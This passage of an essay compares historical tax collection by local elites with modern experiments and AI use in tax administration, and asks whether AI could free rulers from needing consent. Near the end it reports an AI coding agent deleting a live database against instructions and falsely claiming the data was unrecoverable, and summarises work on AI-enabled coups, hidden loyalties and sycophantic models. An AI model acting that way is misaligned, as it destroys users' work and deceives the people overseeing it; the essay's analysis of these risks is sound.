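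### Hungary: Joseph II and the counties

Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands from 1780 to 1790, went further than Charles and tried to replace the local officers as well as the assembly. His mother, Maria Theresa, had last called Hungary's diet in 1764. In about fifty counties, Hungarian nobles met, elected the local officials and ran taxation, justice and recruitment. They paid no regular direct tax on their own land. Joseph avoided being crowned king of Hungary because he would have had to swear to uphold these rights.

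In 1785 Joseph II divided Hungary into ten districts, put a royal commissioner in charge of each and turned the counties' chief elected officers into salaried appointees. He largely stopped the county assemblies from meeting. In 1786 he ordered a survey of all land, noble and peasant, as the basis for a single land tax. The survey would let the crown find out what Hungarian nobles owned without asking them, which it had never been able to do before.

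The new tax raised nothing in Hungary because the surveyors never finished their work. Joseph was still building an administration there while the survey was under way. The crown kept collecting the existing peasant tax, which the diet of 1764–65 had set at about 3.9 million florins a year. Joseph carried out a similar survey in his Austrian and Bohemian lands, where the crown already had district officials, and his land tax took effect there in November 1789.

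Hungarian nobles obstructed the survey and objected just as strongly to Joseph's 1784 decree making German the language of government. But he did not give way until he was at war. When he needed recruits and grain from Hungary for his campaign against the Ottoman Empire, which began in 1788, many counties demanded a diet. By the end of 1789 the Austrian Netherlands had rebelled, and Prussia was encouraging the Hungarian opposition.

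In January 1790, three weeks before he died, Joseph withdrew nearly all his Hungarian reforms, keeping mainly religious toleration and the personal freedom he had given the serfs. Nobles in several counties burned the survey papers in public.

His brother and successor, Leopold II, called the diet that summer. Its laws of 1790–91 said that a king could not tax or legislate without it and had to summon it every three years. The emperor Francis broke this law after 1812 by not calling a diet for thirteen years. In the early 1820s he tried to raise recruits and collect the tax in silver instead of less valuable paper money, which in effect more than doubled the tax. Counties refused to cooperate, so he sent commissioners with soldiers, but in 1825 he called the diet after all.

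This second attempt strengthens the Hungarian case because Francis was at peace and had troops to spare, yet still found it very hard to govern for long against the nobles who ran the counties. Those nobles protected Hungary from royal taxation, but they were defending a system in which peasants paid almost all direct taxes.

### Lower Austria: ten years' consent at once

Maria Theresa had dealt with the estates of her Austrian lands more cautiously. In the 1740s she lost the rich province of Silesia to Frederick the Great of Prussia, and she wanted an army of 108,000 men in case he attacked again. Her adviser Friedrich Wilhelm von Haugwitz calculated that this would cost about 14 million florins a year. He proposed that the estates of each province agree to a fixed yearly sum for ten years, rather than negotiate their grants year by year as before. Nobles would pay tax on their own land,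 though at a lower rate than peasants.

Haugwitz left most of the tax collection to the estates. The crown took over the supply of troops, which had given the estates much influence over the army. In 1749 it set up new provincial offices to supervise finance and administration, and in 1753 it added district officials in Lower Austria, the province around Vienna. The queen's officials could now monitor the estates' work, but they did not yet try to do all of it.

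Lower Austria's share came to about two million florins a year. The strongest opposition came from inside the government. Count Friedrich Harrach, the Bohemian chancellor, wanted to give the estates more control of taxation instead of less. Lower Austria's estates agreed to the tax after negotiating, but Carinthia's refused, and Maria Theresa imposed it there by royal right. After that, the other provinces had to take seriously the possibility that she would tax them without their agreement.

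In *The Sinews of Habsburg Power* (2018), William Godsey follows the estates of Lower Austria from 1650 to 1820 and finds that they remained important to the Habsburg war effort. Historians used to think the Austrian estates stopped mattering in 1748–49. But the Lower Austrian estates continued to collect taxes, and they borrowed for the crown on their own credit, paying the interest from the taxes they handled. The government still found them useful when Joseph II damaged them by abolishing their standing committee in the 1780s. Leopold II restored the committee, and the estates lasted until 1848.

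Godsey's work is important evidence that officials and estates could complement each other for a long time. The crown's officials made the estates more reliable tax collectors, and the estates gave the crown access to lenders. In Holland, a similar arrangement under Charles V eventually helped the provincial assembly take control of spending. Lower Austria's estates never gained that control. Their credit justified their place in negotiations with the crown, but the money they raised served an army they did not control.

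### Collecting a tax and refusing it

Lower Austria, Burgundy and Languedoc all kept their assemblies, as Hungary did, but the powers of these assemblies were very different.

| Assembly | Who collected direct taxes after the dispute | Could it still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Dauphiné | Royal élus and villagers | No, it had stopped meeting |
| Burgundy and Languedoc | The estates | Rarely, though it could bargain |
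| English parliament | Local officers at first | Yes |
| Hungarian diet | The counties | Yes, when the king called it |
| Lower Austria | The estates, under crown supervision | Hardly, once it had agreed for ten years |

These cases partly support the claim that assemblies survived where rulers lacked bureaucracies. Rulers usually kept estates whose work would have been expensive to replace. Dauphiné lost its estates when royal élus took over, and Joseph had to retreat in Hungary because he couldn't build a new administration fast enough. Ship money fits less well, since the lack of royal officials took five years to matter.

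But an assembly that collected taxes could not necessarily refuse them. The estates of Burgundy and Lower Austria did at least as much of the collecting as anybody in the English parliament, but they had no way to block a ruler's demand across all of his or her territory. Louis XIV and Maria Theresa each bargained with one province at a time. If Burgundy held out, Louis still received Languedoc's money, and he could send troops to be fed at Burgundy's expense. Charles met obstruction across most of England at once, and under the last writ only a few counties paid more than half of their charge. Hungary's counties could also resist together, and they shared a demand for a diet.

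This suggests that assemblies survived because rulers depended on local elites, while the power to refuse came from the elites' ability to act together. It would also explain why the crown could let estates become richer and better at their work without much danger to itself, since collecting taxes more efficiently did not necessarily make them stronger opponents.

These cases support only a cautious conclusion. They are famous because something dramatic happened, and a ruler who quietly kept collecting an old tax without consent would have attracted much less attention. The table also leaves out Brandenburg, where the elector used soldiers to collect taxes his diet had not granted. Including it would have made the set look more favourable to rulers. The French provinces shared a king and the two Habsburg cases shared a dynasty, so the table has fewer independent cases than rows.

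All the episodes also come from the seventeenth century or later, when rulers had larger armies and better-trained officials than medieval kings did. The two rulers who failed most completely, Charles and Joseph, were both fighting wars they could not afford. Charles had also angered many Protestants with his changes to the church, and Joseph's language decree had angered Hungarians who might have tolerated a survey. Either man might have kept his tax if he had attempted only that, and in peacetime.

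## Whether local elites, officials or software collect taxes best today

Historians cannot test whether the ship money of the 1630s would have lasted without the Scottish war, but a government today can compare tax collectors by randomly assigning some neighbourhoods to local notables and others to its own agents. A large difference in revenue would then probably come from who did the collecting.

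In 2018, the provincial government of Kasaï-Central, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, compared tax collection by local elites with collection by officials in its capital, Kananga. The city has more than a million people, and in the years before the trial the province collected about thirty US cents per person a year in taxes. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues designed the experiment with the government and report the results in *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2022).

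### Chiefs and state agents in Kananga

Elders in each part of Kananga choose a city chief, and the government approves the choice as a formality. Chiefs often serve for life, without a regular salary. They settle disputes and organise their neighbours to repair roads. The state's agents were contractors, on average 28 years younger than the chiefs. The best of them could hope for a permanent job at the tax ministry.

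Chiefs and agents did the same work for the same pay. They listed every property, sorted the houses by building material and asked for a flat yearly tax, about $2 for a mudbrick house and $9 for a concrete one. They then had the rest of the month to go back to people who hadn't paid. They earned a small fee for each house they registered, plus an average of 30 per cent of the money they handed in.

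| Who collected | Neighbourhoods | Share of owners who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (owners had to go to the ministry) | 5 | 0.1% |
| State agents | 110 | 6.3% |
| State agents who first consulted the chief | 80 | About 2 points more than agents alone |
| Chiefs | 111 | 9.5% |

In the other fifty neighbourhoods, a chief and an agent worked as a pair.

Chiefs raised 44 per cent more revenue than agents. They also cost less, so each dollar the government spent on collection brought in 53 per cent more. The sums were tiny, though. Agents raised the equivalent of 12 cents per property, and chiefs about 5 cents more.

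Chiefs also took more bribes. On most of Balán and colleagues' measures, households were about 2 percentage points more likely to have paid a bribe to a chief than to an agent, although a survey soon after collection found no difference. The usual bribe was a third of the charge on a mudbrick house, and people nearly always paid it instead of the tax. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government should still prefer chiefs unless it thinks a dollar paid in bribes does fifteen times as much harm as a dollar of revenue does good. They found no sign that using chiefs made people trust the government less.

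All the extra payments came from owners of cheaper houses. These owners seem to have had about as much income and cash as the people who paid agents, so the chiefs had apparently found households that could afford the tax but didn't look as if they could.

### What the chiefs knew

Chiefs' advantage over agents appeared only after registration, when collectors could choose which households to visit again. Fewer than half of households received a second visit, so this choice mattered a great deal. Chiefs made no more visits than agents, and they don't seem to have been more persuasive. During registration, when every collector had to go from house to house in order, chiefs persuaded no more people to pay than agents did.

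In some neighbourhoods, agents consulted the chief before collecting, which helps show how much of the chiefs' advantage came from knowledge. The agents spent half a day going through the register with him line by line, and he rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. They then collected without him. They raised about 31 per cent more revenue than agents who had no such help. Compared with those unassisted agents, they also increased the number of people paying by roughly 70 per cent as much as chiefs did when they collected the tax themselves. Agents did better still if the chief they consulted had scored well on a quiz about his neighbours.

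This knowledge differed from the kind that matters most in the theory of information asymmetry. The tax was a flat charge that anyone could work out by looking at the walls, so nobody needed the chief to assess it. He made collection easier because he knew who had cash and was likely to pay. He passed on most of what he knew in one meeting, and the government gave him no share in power in return. Such knowledge goes out of date as people lose jobs or move away, but a ruler who can update it in half a day has little reason to call an assembly.

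The state's agents could probably have learned some of what chiefs knew about their neighbours for themselves. Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Collecting Taxes Erode the Accountability of Informal Leaders?*, found that chiefs who had collected the tax later gave more aid to poor households, because going door to door had taught them who was in need.

In *Local Taxation and Development Finance in the DRC*, Adjisse, Blimpo and Castañeda Dower (2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed that chiefs collected more, but found the evidence that chiefs' knowledge explained this less robust. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2024) replied in *Response to Adjisse, Blimpo, and Castañeda Dower* that one check in the reanalysis had discarded 91 per cent of the sample and that another had mostly added noise. The first objection is persuasive, since almost any result becomes less certain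 with so little data left.

As Adjisse and colleagues also point out, the tax could never have raised much. Even if the owner of every registered property had paid in full, the city would have raised about $125,000 a year, or roughly 12 cents per resident.

### Whether taxed citizens asked for a say

Two years before this trial, the same government had tried to tax most of Kananga's residents for the first time. The national government had split up the old province in 2015, which took away a diamond-producing territory and, according to the finance minister, 40 per cent of Kananga's revenue.

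In 2016 the government again chose neighbourhoods at random, sending tax collectors to some and planning to reach the others later. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compares the two groups. In taxed neighbourhoods 11.6 per cent of owners paid, against 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Early the next year the government held five public meetings about taxes and spending and invited people from both groups. People could also leave an anonymous evaluation of the government in a box downtown. Attending a meeting or submitting an evaluation cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time.

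An average of eight months after the collectors had come, people in taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do at least one of these things, an increase of 31 per cent. Many who spoke at the meetings wanted better public services before they would pay. One asked "so why should we pay?" after complaining that erosion was threatening the neighbourhoods while the government did nothing.

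Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't. Being on the register seemed to be what mattered. This suggests bargaining, because someone who hasn't paid still has something to withhold. But some people who had already paid also took part, so Weigel thinks the campaign may also have convinced residents that the government was now capable enough to be worth talking to. Residents reported having less to do with their chiefs, as if the state had begun to replace them.

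The experiment is good evidence that taxing people can make them want a say in government. The bargaining theory also requires the ruler to give them one, and Weigel did not measure concessions. The government had cancelled the elections due in 2016 and 2017, and a public meeting had no power to refuse a tax. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation, points out that results from a first tax campaign also can't show what happens once people are used to tax collectors. Weigel does not claim that the results should change how historians interpret European history.

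### How far a house tax resembles a medieval subsidy

The governments that levied Kananga's tax and the English fifteenth and tenth both knew very little about what people owned, so they settled for a crude charge that was easy to administer. Both also found that neighbours could do work that was difficult for a stranger.

The largest difference between the English cases and the Kananga trial is enforcement. A village deputy in Lincolnshire could take a man's oxen, and Charles I eventually received almost 97 per cent of the ship money he demanded in 1635. In Kananga the government rarely punished homeowners who didn't pay, and at least nine owners in ten paid nothing, regardless of who collected. The trial therefore compares two ways of asking for a nearly voluntary payment, and the ranking might change if chiefs, like English constables, had to seize their neighbours' goods.

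Taxpayers in Kananga also had less reason to inform on each other. Unlike villagers who shared a fixed quota, they did not have to make up for a neighbour who didn't pay.

The type of property being taxed also matters, especially for judging new technology. Medieval subsidies fell mostly on movable goods, which are hard to count from outside, whereas a house stays in place and its materials are visible. Software that values houses well might do much worse with grain or cattle.

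Finally, unlike barons, the chiefs had no soldiers to offer and no assembly in which to refuse the tax, so they are closer to the village deputies, or at most to the Essex knights who collected for Edward I. Trials like this can test whether local people know something useful that the state's agents don't, but not whether a ruler would share power to get that knowledge.

### Maps, formulas and audits

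In Ghana, many properties have no proper address, so collectors struggle to find the owners, which makes collection expensive. The International Growth Centre's *Building tax capacity at scale* puts the average cost of collecting local property taxes at 55 per cent of the revenue, against 0.2 per cent in the United States.

In a trial in Ghana, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022, *Technology and Tax Capacity*) gave randomly chosen tax collectors tablets with property maps. The trial covered 8,120 homes and businesses, according to J-PAL's *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana*. Collectors with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills than the others but collected 103 per cent more tax.

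The amount collected per bill rose by about 60 per cent. Had it stayed the same, revenue would have risen by only 27 per cent. Dzansi and colleagues explain the higher amount per bill by saying that collectors spent less time looking for houses and got better at concentrating on people who were likely to pay, as the chiefs in Kananga had done well. So the map directly replaced local knowledge of where houses were, and seems to have made it easier for outsiders to learn who was likely to pay.

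A tax collector can't work out what a house is worth from a map. This is a serious problem in Dakar, the capital of Senegal, where Knebelmann, Pouliquen and colleagues estimate that the state has fewer than a fifth of property owners in its tax net and collects only 9 per cent of what the property tax could yield. During the tax administration's digital property census there, the country's first, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly varied how far valuations relied on officials' judgement and how far on an algorithm. They then compared the valuations with those of professional real estate assessors.

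The algorithm's valuations were significantly more accurate than the officials'. They were also fairer, since owners of similar properties got more similar bills and the tax followed differences in value more closely. This matters more for the theory than the results from Kananga or Ghana, because the theory holds that assessment is the hardest job to do without local help. At least for city buildings, a formula with census data can do it better than officials in the field. The trial didn't compare the formula with chiefs or other local notables, who might have known more than the officials.

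Owners' appeals may undermine even a good valuation. Kampala, Uganda's capital, revalued properties in its central division and then let owners appeal to a valuation court. IGC (2025) found that both the revaluation and the appeals appeared to make the assessments more regressive, meaning they weighed relatively more heavily on cheaper properties.

Software did much worse in another Senegalese experiment, which Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues describe in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. Tax inspectors chose half of the country's audits for the year, and a simple risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the formula, and these audits uncovered less evasion. The gap in evasion uncovered is uncertain, because the World Bank's version of the paper puts it at 47 per cent and another version puts it at 89 per cent.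 The formula was also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The two Senegalese results are compatible, because an algorithm can value a house from its recorded features, but a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the records. Inspectors may have heard things about local businesses that weren't in any file. Current AI systems are far more capable than this kind of risk score and might be better at choosing which firms to audit. Inspectors would still have to carry out the audits, though, and some of the risk score's poor results may come from audits that never happened.

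### What tax authorities use AI for

Tax authorities have taken up AI quickly. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) notes that the first international survey of revenue administrations, around 2015, included no questions about AI. By 2023, 69 per cent of the authorities surveyed were using it and another 24 per cent planned to, according to RegFollower's summary of the same report.

Tax agencies mostly use AI for detection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. Of the members that used AI, 79 per cent used it for enforcement and compliance. *Tax Agencies Using AI Mainly To Flag Fraud, OECD Says* (Olivo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the OECD again named evasion and fraud as the main targets. The Greek authority, for example, compares satellite images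 to find new buildings and swimming pools that their owners haven't declared. This is the nearest modern equivalent to an official who can survey the fields himself, and both methods work because the property is visible.

Tax authorities also use AI for tasks that have little to do with detecting noncompliance. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026) lists virtual assistants that answer taxpayers' questions and tools that help officials make administrative decisions. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) describes a broader shift from calculating taxes to predicting who is likely to not comply.

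The reported gains from software are mostly in time and staff. An OECD official said in June 2026 that some authorities had cut the time they spend tracking unpaid value-added tax from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025) reports that 60 per cent of administrations have fewer staff than before, and that the number of people each employee serves rose by about 15 per cent between 2014 and 2023. It credits digital tools as well as AI. Comparisons over time like these can't separate the effects of the two, and they are less informative than the randomised trials in Ghana and Senegal.

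Authorities also have to collect the unpaid tax they find. Over the same decade, unpaid tax fell by around 10 per cent relative to what authorities collected, so enforcement improved a little. But rich countries rely heavily on information from employers and banks, and many employers deduct income tax before they pay wages. In a sense these firms are today's unpaid collectors, with much better records than a village deputy had. According to Balán and colleagues, such information is a large part of why rich countries can collect 30 to 40 per cent of national output in tax. They expect the chiefs in Kananga to lose their advantage if the Congolese state ever acquires it.

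AI may take a long time to replace local knowledge in the states that most need a substitute for it, because those states are the least ready to use AI. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for governments, puts data, skills and rules for using AI first. In Kananga, most provincial government offices still keep their records on paper and most of the local economy is informal, so an AI system would have little data to work with.

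Where states do have the data, mistakes can spread quickly. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to check, and for some years the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials made the decisions under very strict rules, and they wrongly made thousands of families repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

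## Whether AI administration would free rulers from needing elite consent

People, including members of parliament, eventually exposed the Dutch benefits affair. Some writers on AI worry that such checks could disappear if software did most of a government's work.

The argument that AI would free rulers from needing elite consent resembles the one about medieval assemblies. It holds that AI makes it cheap to assess and collect taxes and to run government offices, so a ruler needs fewer people to cooperate, and those he no longer needs can't stop him by refusing. "Ruler" here must include presidents and prime ministers. The people whose refusal matters now include soldiers, civil servants and ordinary taxpayers, as well as the kind of landowners and merchants who sat in medieval assemblies.

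Experiments support part of the first step, because software has done well at valuing houses, but not at choosing which firms to audit. Cheaper administration could also weaken an assembly before anyone replaced any officials, as in the numerical example. The second step has barely begun, and the third is a prediction based mostly on history.

### Who pays and who collects

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their view, states serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive, and Levi's point that tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced.

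On taxation, Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with who pays than with who collects. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, productive or content. They compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The closest medieval parallel is a king with a large demesne or a silver mine, rather than a king with good tax officials.

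Suppose a government raises 100 a year in taxes, 80 from ordinary people's pay and spending and 20 from AI companies. If half the people refuse to pay, it loses 40. If the proportions are reversed, the same tax strike costs it only 10, even if its officials are the same.

This part of the argument is still conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that about 60 per cent of US output has gone to labour for over a century. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, cites figures that show a modest fall, from about 64 to 58 per cent of national income. Either way, a government that taxes pay still has a great deal to lose if people stop working or paying tax. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption they share, that AI will keep improving without interruption. That assumption has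 held up well so far, but it doesn't determine who would own the profits or how easily a government could tax them.

Ownership matters because people with movable wealth can bargain even with a well-informed ruler. Boix, who also studied medieval parliaments with Abramson, thinks AI could help democracy in this respect, since digital know-how can be used almost anywhere and is hard for one government to control. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) considers the opposite possibility, that data and computing power will be more like oil.

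Both could be partly right. A company can copy its software to another country quickly, but it can't easily move a data centre. Even if AI companies bargained successfully, they might bargain only for themselves. The French king depended on his office-holders, but this did nothing to bring back the Estates General.

### Soldiers, workers and clerks

Von Knebel reviewed research on why rulers and elites agreed to share power and found three main kinds of explanation: economic growth that made societies more equal, the need for large armies, and the need for educated workers. He also notes that elites in early democracies needed other people to carry out and enforce their policies, which is close to the claim that assemblies survived where rulers lacked bureaucracies. Large-scale automation could weaken all of these reasons for sharing power at once.

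He thinks democracies are most likely to lose their advantage in handling information. Soviet planners could never process enough information to run the economy well from the centre. An AI system might do this much better, and a government that ignored privacy could give it more data to work with. This would reduce the information asymmetry that, according to Ahmed and Stasavage, led early rulers to consult councils.

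The review contains no new data, and von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases. Some of its explanations concern how ordinary people gained the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the English parliament had gained control of taxation. A theory about factory workers and conscripts may correctly explain mass voting but explain little about why assemblies of landowners survived.

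Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a much faster way for a small group to take power. Coups have so far required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do their work, a head of government or the head of an AI company might need hardly anybody. They are most worried about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that someone has secretly trained to have hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use. They rely on reasoning and scenarios because there is no known coup of this kind.

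The historical evidence suggests that the military part of these arguments deserves at least as much weight as the part about tax offices. In Brandenburg the elector used troops to collect money that his diet had not granted, and in Denmark and Catalonia the assemblies lost before new officials arrived. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government today can't treat its police and soldiers, or the population they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

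### AI and democracy since 2010

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, report that advances in AI and in information and communication technology over the past ten years hindered democracy in many countries. Governments and civil society groups can both use these technologies, but governments can benefit more because they usually have better access to large administrative datasets. Chu and colleagues tested three hypotheses statistically and proved in a formal model that, if governments do have this advantage, better technology helps the rulers of authoritarian states and fragile democracies control civil society.

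This is the most relevant statistical work on the question, but it treats AI together with information and communication technology in general, so it can't isolate AI's contribution. For most of those ten years, governments had much less capable AI than they have now. The formal result assumes that rulers benefit more than their opponents, and it applies to countries where democracy was already weak or absent. The work does not test whether a government that replaced its officials with software would stop needing its parliament.

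Chehoudi's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* uses data from 2010 to 2023 on 72 countries that had published national AI strategies. It compares changes within each country and accounts for changes that affected all countries at once. Countries tended to become less democratic as their AI development increased. Cause could run either way, since a government that wants more control may invest in AI to get it. A security crisis, for example, could also have caused both changes.

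Chehoudi also suggests that countries with well-established parliamentary systems may cope better with AI than those with presidential systems. An assembly's power to remove the government could explain such a difference, but the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

China has probably gone further than any other country in using digital technology for political control. Yet Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, report that recorded protests there have kept rising. People still protest about unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution, and the protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022 grew over several months despite heavy censorship. The rise doesn't show that surveillance failed, because it may have prevented many other protests.

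Carrozza and colleagues also describe how much the Chinese system depends on people. Neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police watched residents long before facial recognition cameras existed, and they still do. So far, the technology has supplemented their work more than it has replaced them. But a government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance system, and Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help would-be autocrats in this position more than it helps established ones. Like the medieval rulers who lacked bureaucracies, these would-be autocrats have few officials, but medieval rulers could not buy a ready-made administration.

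A ready-made AI system still needs accurate data. The more a government punishes people for what they say and do, the more they hide, and the less its AI can learn from their behaviour. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". A medieval district that pleaded poverty after a good harvest had a similar reason to hide the truth. The problem is likely to be worse for political opinions than for taxes, because software can value a house without relying on its owner's word.

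### Why good tax offices have not closed parliaments

Rich democracies have had capable tax bureaucracies for about a century and collect a much larger share of national output than Song China did, yet they have kept their parliaments. If rulers could do without elite consent once they had an administration that could find out what people earned and make them pay, many of these parliaments should have disappeared long ago.

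Boix provides some of the best evidence for this objection. He counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. About half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person (in 1996 dollars), and another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000. Rich countries generally have strong administrations, so it seems a government can have excellent tax officials for decades without its parliament collapsing.

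Boix also expects elections to help democracies adapt to AI. If automation hurts enough voters, politicians have a reason to respond, for instance by paying for education or redistributing income. This works only if politicians still answer to voters, and he worries that the owners of AI companies could use their money to prevent that. He notes that the richest 0.01 per cent of US households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012.

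The income figures are reassuring about the past, but they end in 2007 and don't separate the effect of tax offices from that of wealth. Von Knebel cites a database in which 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. A supporter of the sequencing argument would add that many of today's parliaments already controlled spending by the time large bureaucracies developed.

Those who worry about AI point out that today's bureaucracies consist of people, who can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. Kulveit and colleagues include officials' discretion in applying the law among the things that keep governments connected to human interests.

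In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of the president's political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee the following year. The United States had one of the most capable tax administrations in the world, but the president could not simply use it against his opponents, because Walters refused and Shultz supported him.

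Secrets are also harder to keep when more officials know them. Suppose an illegal order requires help from 500 people, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. If software does most of the work and only 20 people have to know, that chance rises to about 82 per cent.

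Real officials don't decide independently. A frightening punishment can silence all of them, and one open refusal can encourage others. Involving fewer people also doesn't always make a government's secrets safer. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed a huge amount about American surveillance because he had access to the computer systems that stored the documents.

However, officials are an unreliable check. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Germany in 1933, one of the breakdowns Boix mentions, had a highly professional civil service, and most civil servants kept working for the new dictatorship. Medieval and early modern officials also often helped rulers weaken assemblies, which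 is the pattern the theory about bureaucracy tries to explain.

The reply to the objection is plausible, but it weakens the original theory. If officials protect parliaments by disobeying, then an assembly's safety depends on whom they feel loyal to, and a large bureaucracy could be safer for it than a small one. Feinman and colleagues similarly found that officials who owed their posts to merit were associated with less autocracy. Software could resemble officials who disobey or officials who comply. Developers can train an AI system to refuse illegal requests, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, or a ruler might obtain one that never refuses him anything.

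### What governments have announced and done

The most direct test would be a government that had replaced a large part of its tax service with AI. The United States seemed to move in this direction in 2025. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about a quarter of its employees in the first half of the year, most of whom accepted offers to leave. In May the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that better technology and the AI boom could help the agency improve collections.

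The employees left before anyone had shown that AI could do their jobs, so this was a staff cut accompanied by a promise about AI. It also had no obvious connection with consent to taxation, since Congress still set the taxes and the agency's budget. Any later change in revenue would be hard to interpret, because the government was changing tax law at the same time.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would take charge of public procurement and keep it free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people find documents. The decree on the new government gave Rama legal responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister. If software came to choose the winners of government contracts, whoever controlled it would gain influence previously spread among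 many officials.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would set up an office to use AI in drafting and reviewing laws. Its rulers have oil revenue and an assembly with only advisory powers, so they already needed little consent.

These governments show that political leaders find the idea of replacing officials with AI attractive, though none had a parliament that lost power because AI made officials unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues expect this attraction, because AI should be cheaper than officials and, if a government can control it, won't take bribes or build up a following of its own. They also expect governments to feel pressure from rivals that adopt it first, much as early modern princes had to match their neighbours' armies.

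Officials who lose their jobs to AI may resist. ECPS's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview published by a research centre on populism, suggests that AI could bring highly skilled workers into populist movements that used to draw mainly on industrial workers. But once dismissed, officials can no longer delay orders or refuse to sign documents, so they would have to rely on votes, protests and lawsuits, the same means other citizens have.

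### Companies, chancellors and unreliable agents

A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would still need someone to supply it. Training and running advanced systems takes chips, electricity, data centres and skilled engineers, and a few companies control much of this. These companies could refuse to supply him or ask for something in return.

In 2018, several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. But other companies continued the work. Like Edward I's tax collectors in Essex, Google was replaceable as long as others were willing to serve. Engineers and companies would have much more power if they acted together, but they currently have no assembly in which to do so.

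Rulers can reduce their dependence on AI companies by using models that anyone may download, or by taking control of a company. They would still need chips and people who knew how to run the system. So AI might replace a ruler's dependence on many officials with dependence on a few suppliers. The public would gain little from this new dependence if the suppliers asked only for contracts and lower taxes.

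The software could also give influence to whoever controls the information it presents. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares this with the situation of Chinese emperors, who had the final say on everything but couldn't read every report or check conditions in every province. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually they had more power than the chief minister.

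An AI system that searches the files, summarises them and drafts a decision would be in much the same position. Approving a well-written draft is quicker than going back through the evidence, so a minister may go on signing decisions without really making them. Niu adds that companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to agree with the user. A ruler who relied on such a model might get as little honest advice as an emperor whose courtiers feared him.

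Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that governments with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. These governments may deal with failures internally, out of public view, or they may make fewer mistakes, and public records can't show which.

The comparison with chancellors matters for the cost of administration, because officials whom a ruler can't check are expensive. An AI system has no household to enrich, but the people who build or maintain it might have one. A ruler who couldn't inspect the system would struggle to tell whether it was serving him or them.

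The system might also fail to do what anyone wanted. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make any changes. It then said the data could not be recovered, but the user recovered it. AI agents have become far more capable since then, but methods for making them follow instructions are still imperfect, and a more capable agent can do more damage when it ignores one. If a similar error wiped out a country's tax records, a ruler who had dismissed his tax officials might have to ask local notables to help assess and collect taxes, as medieval kings did.

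This makes it risky for a ruler to replace all his officials with software, though perhaps not for long if the software becomes more reliable. The risk gives him a reason to keep some experienced officials even when software is cheaper. They might keep a little of their old power to refuse, but he could select a small reserve staff for loyalty much more easily than a whole civil service.

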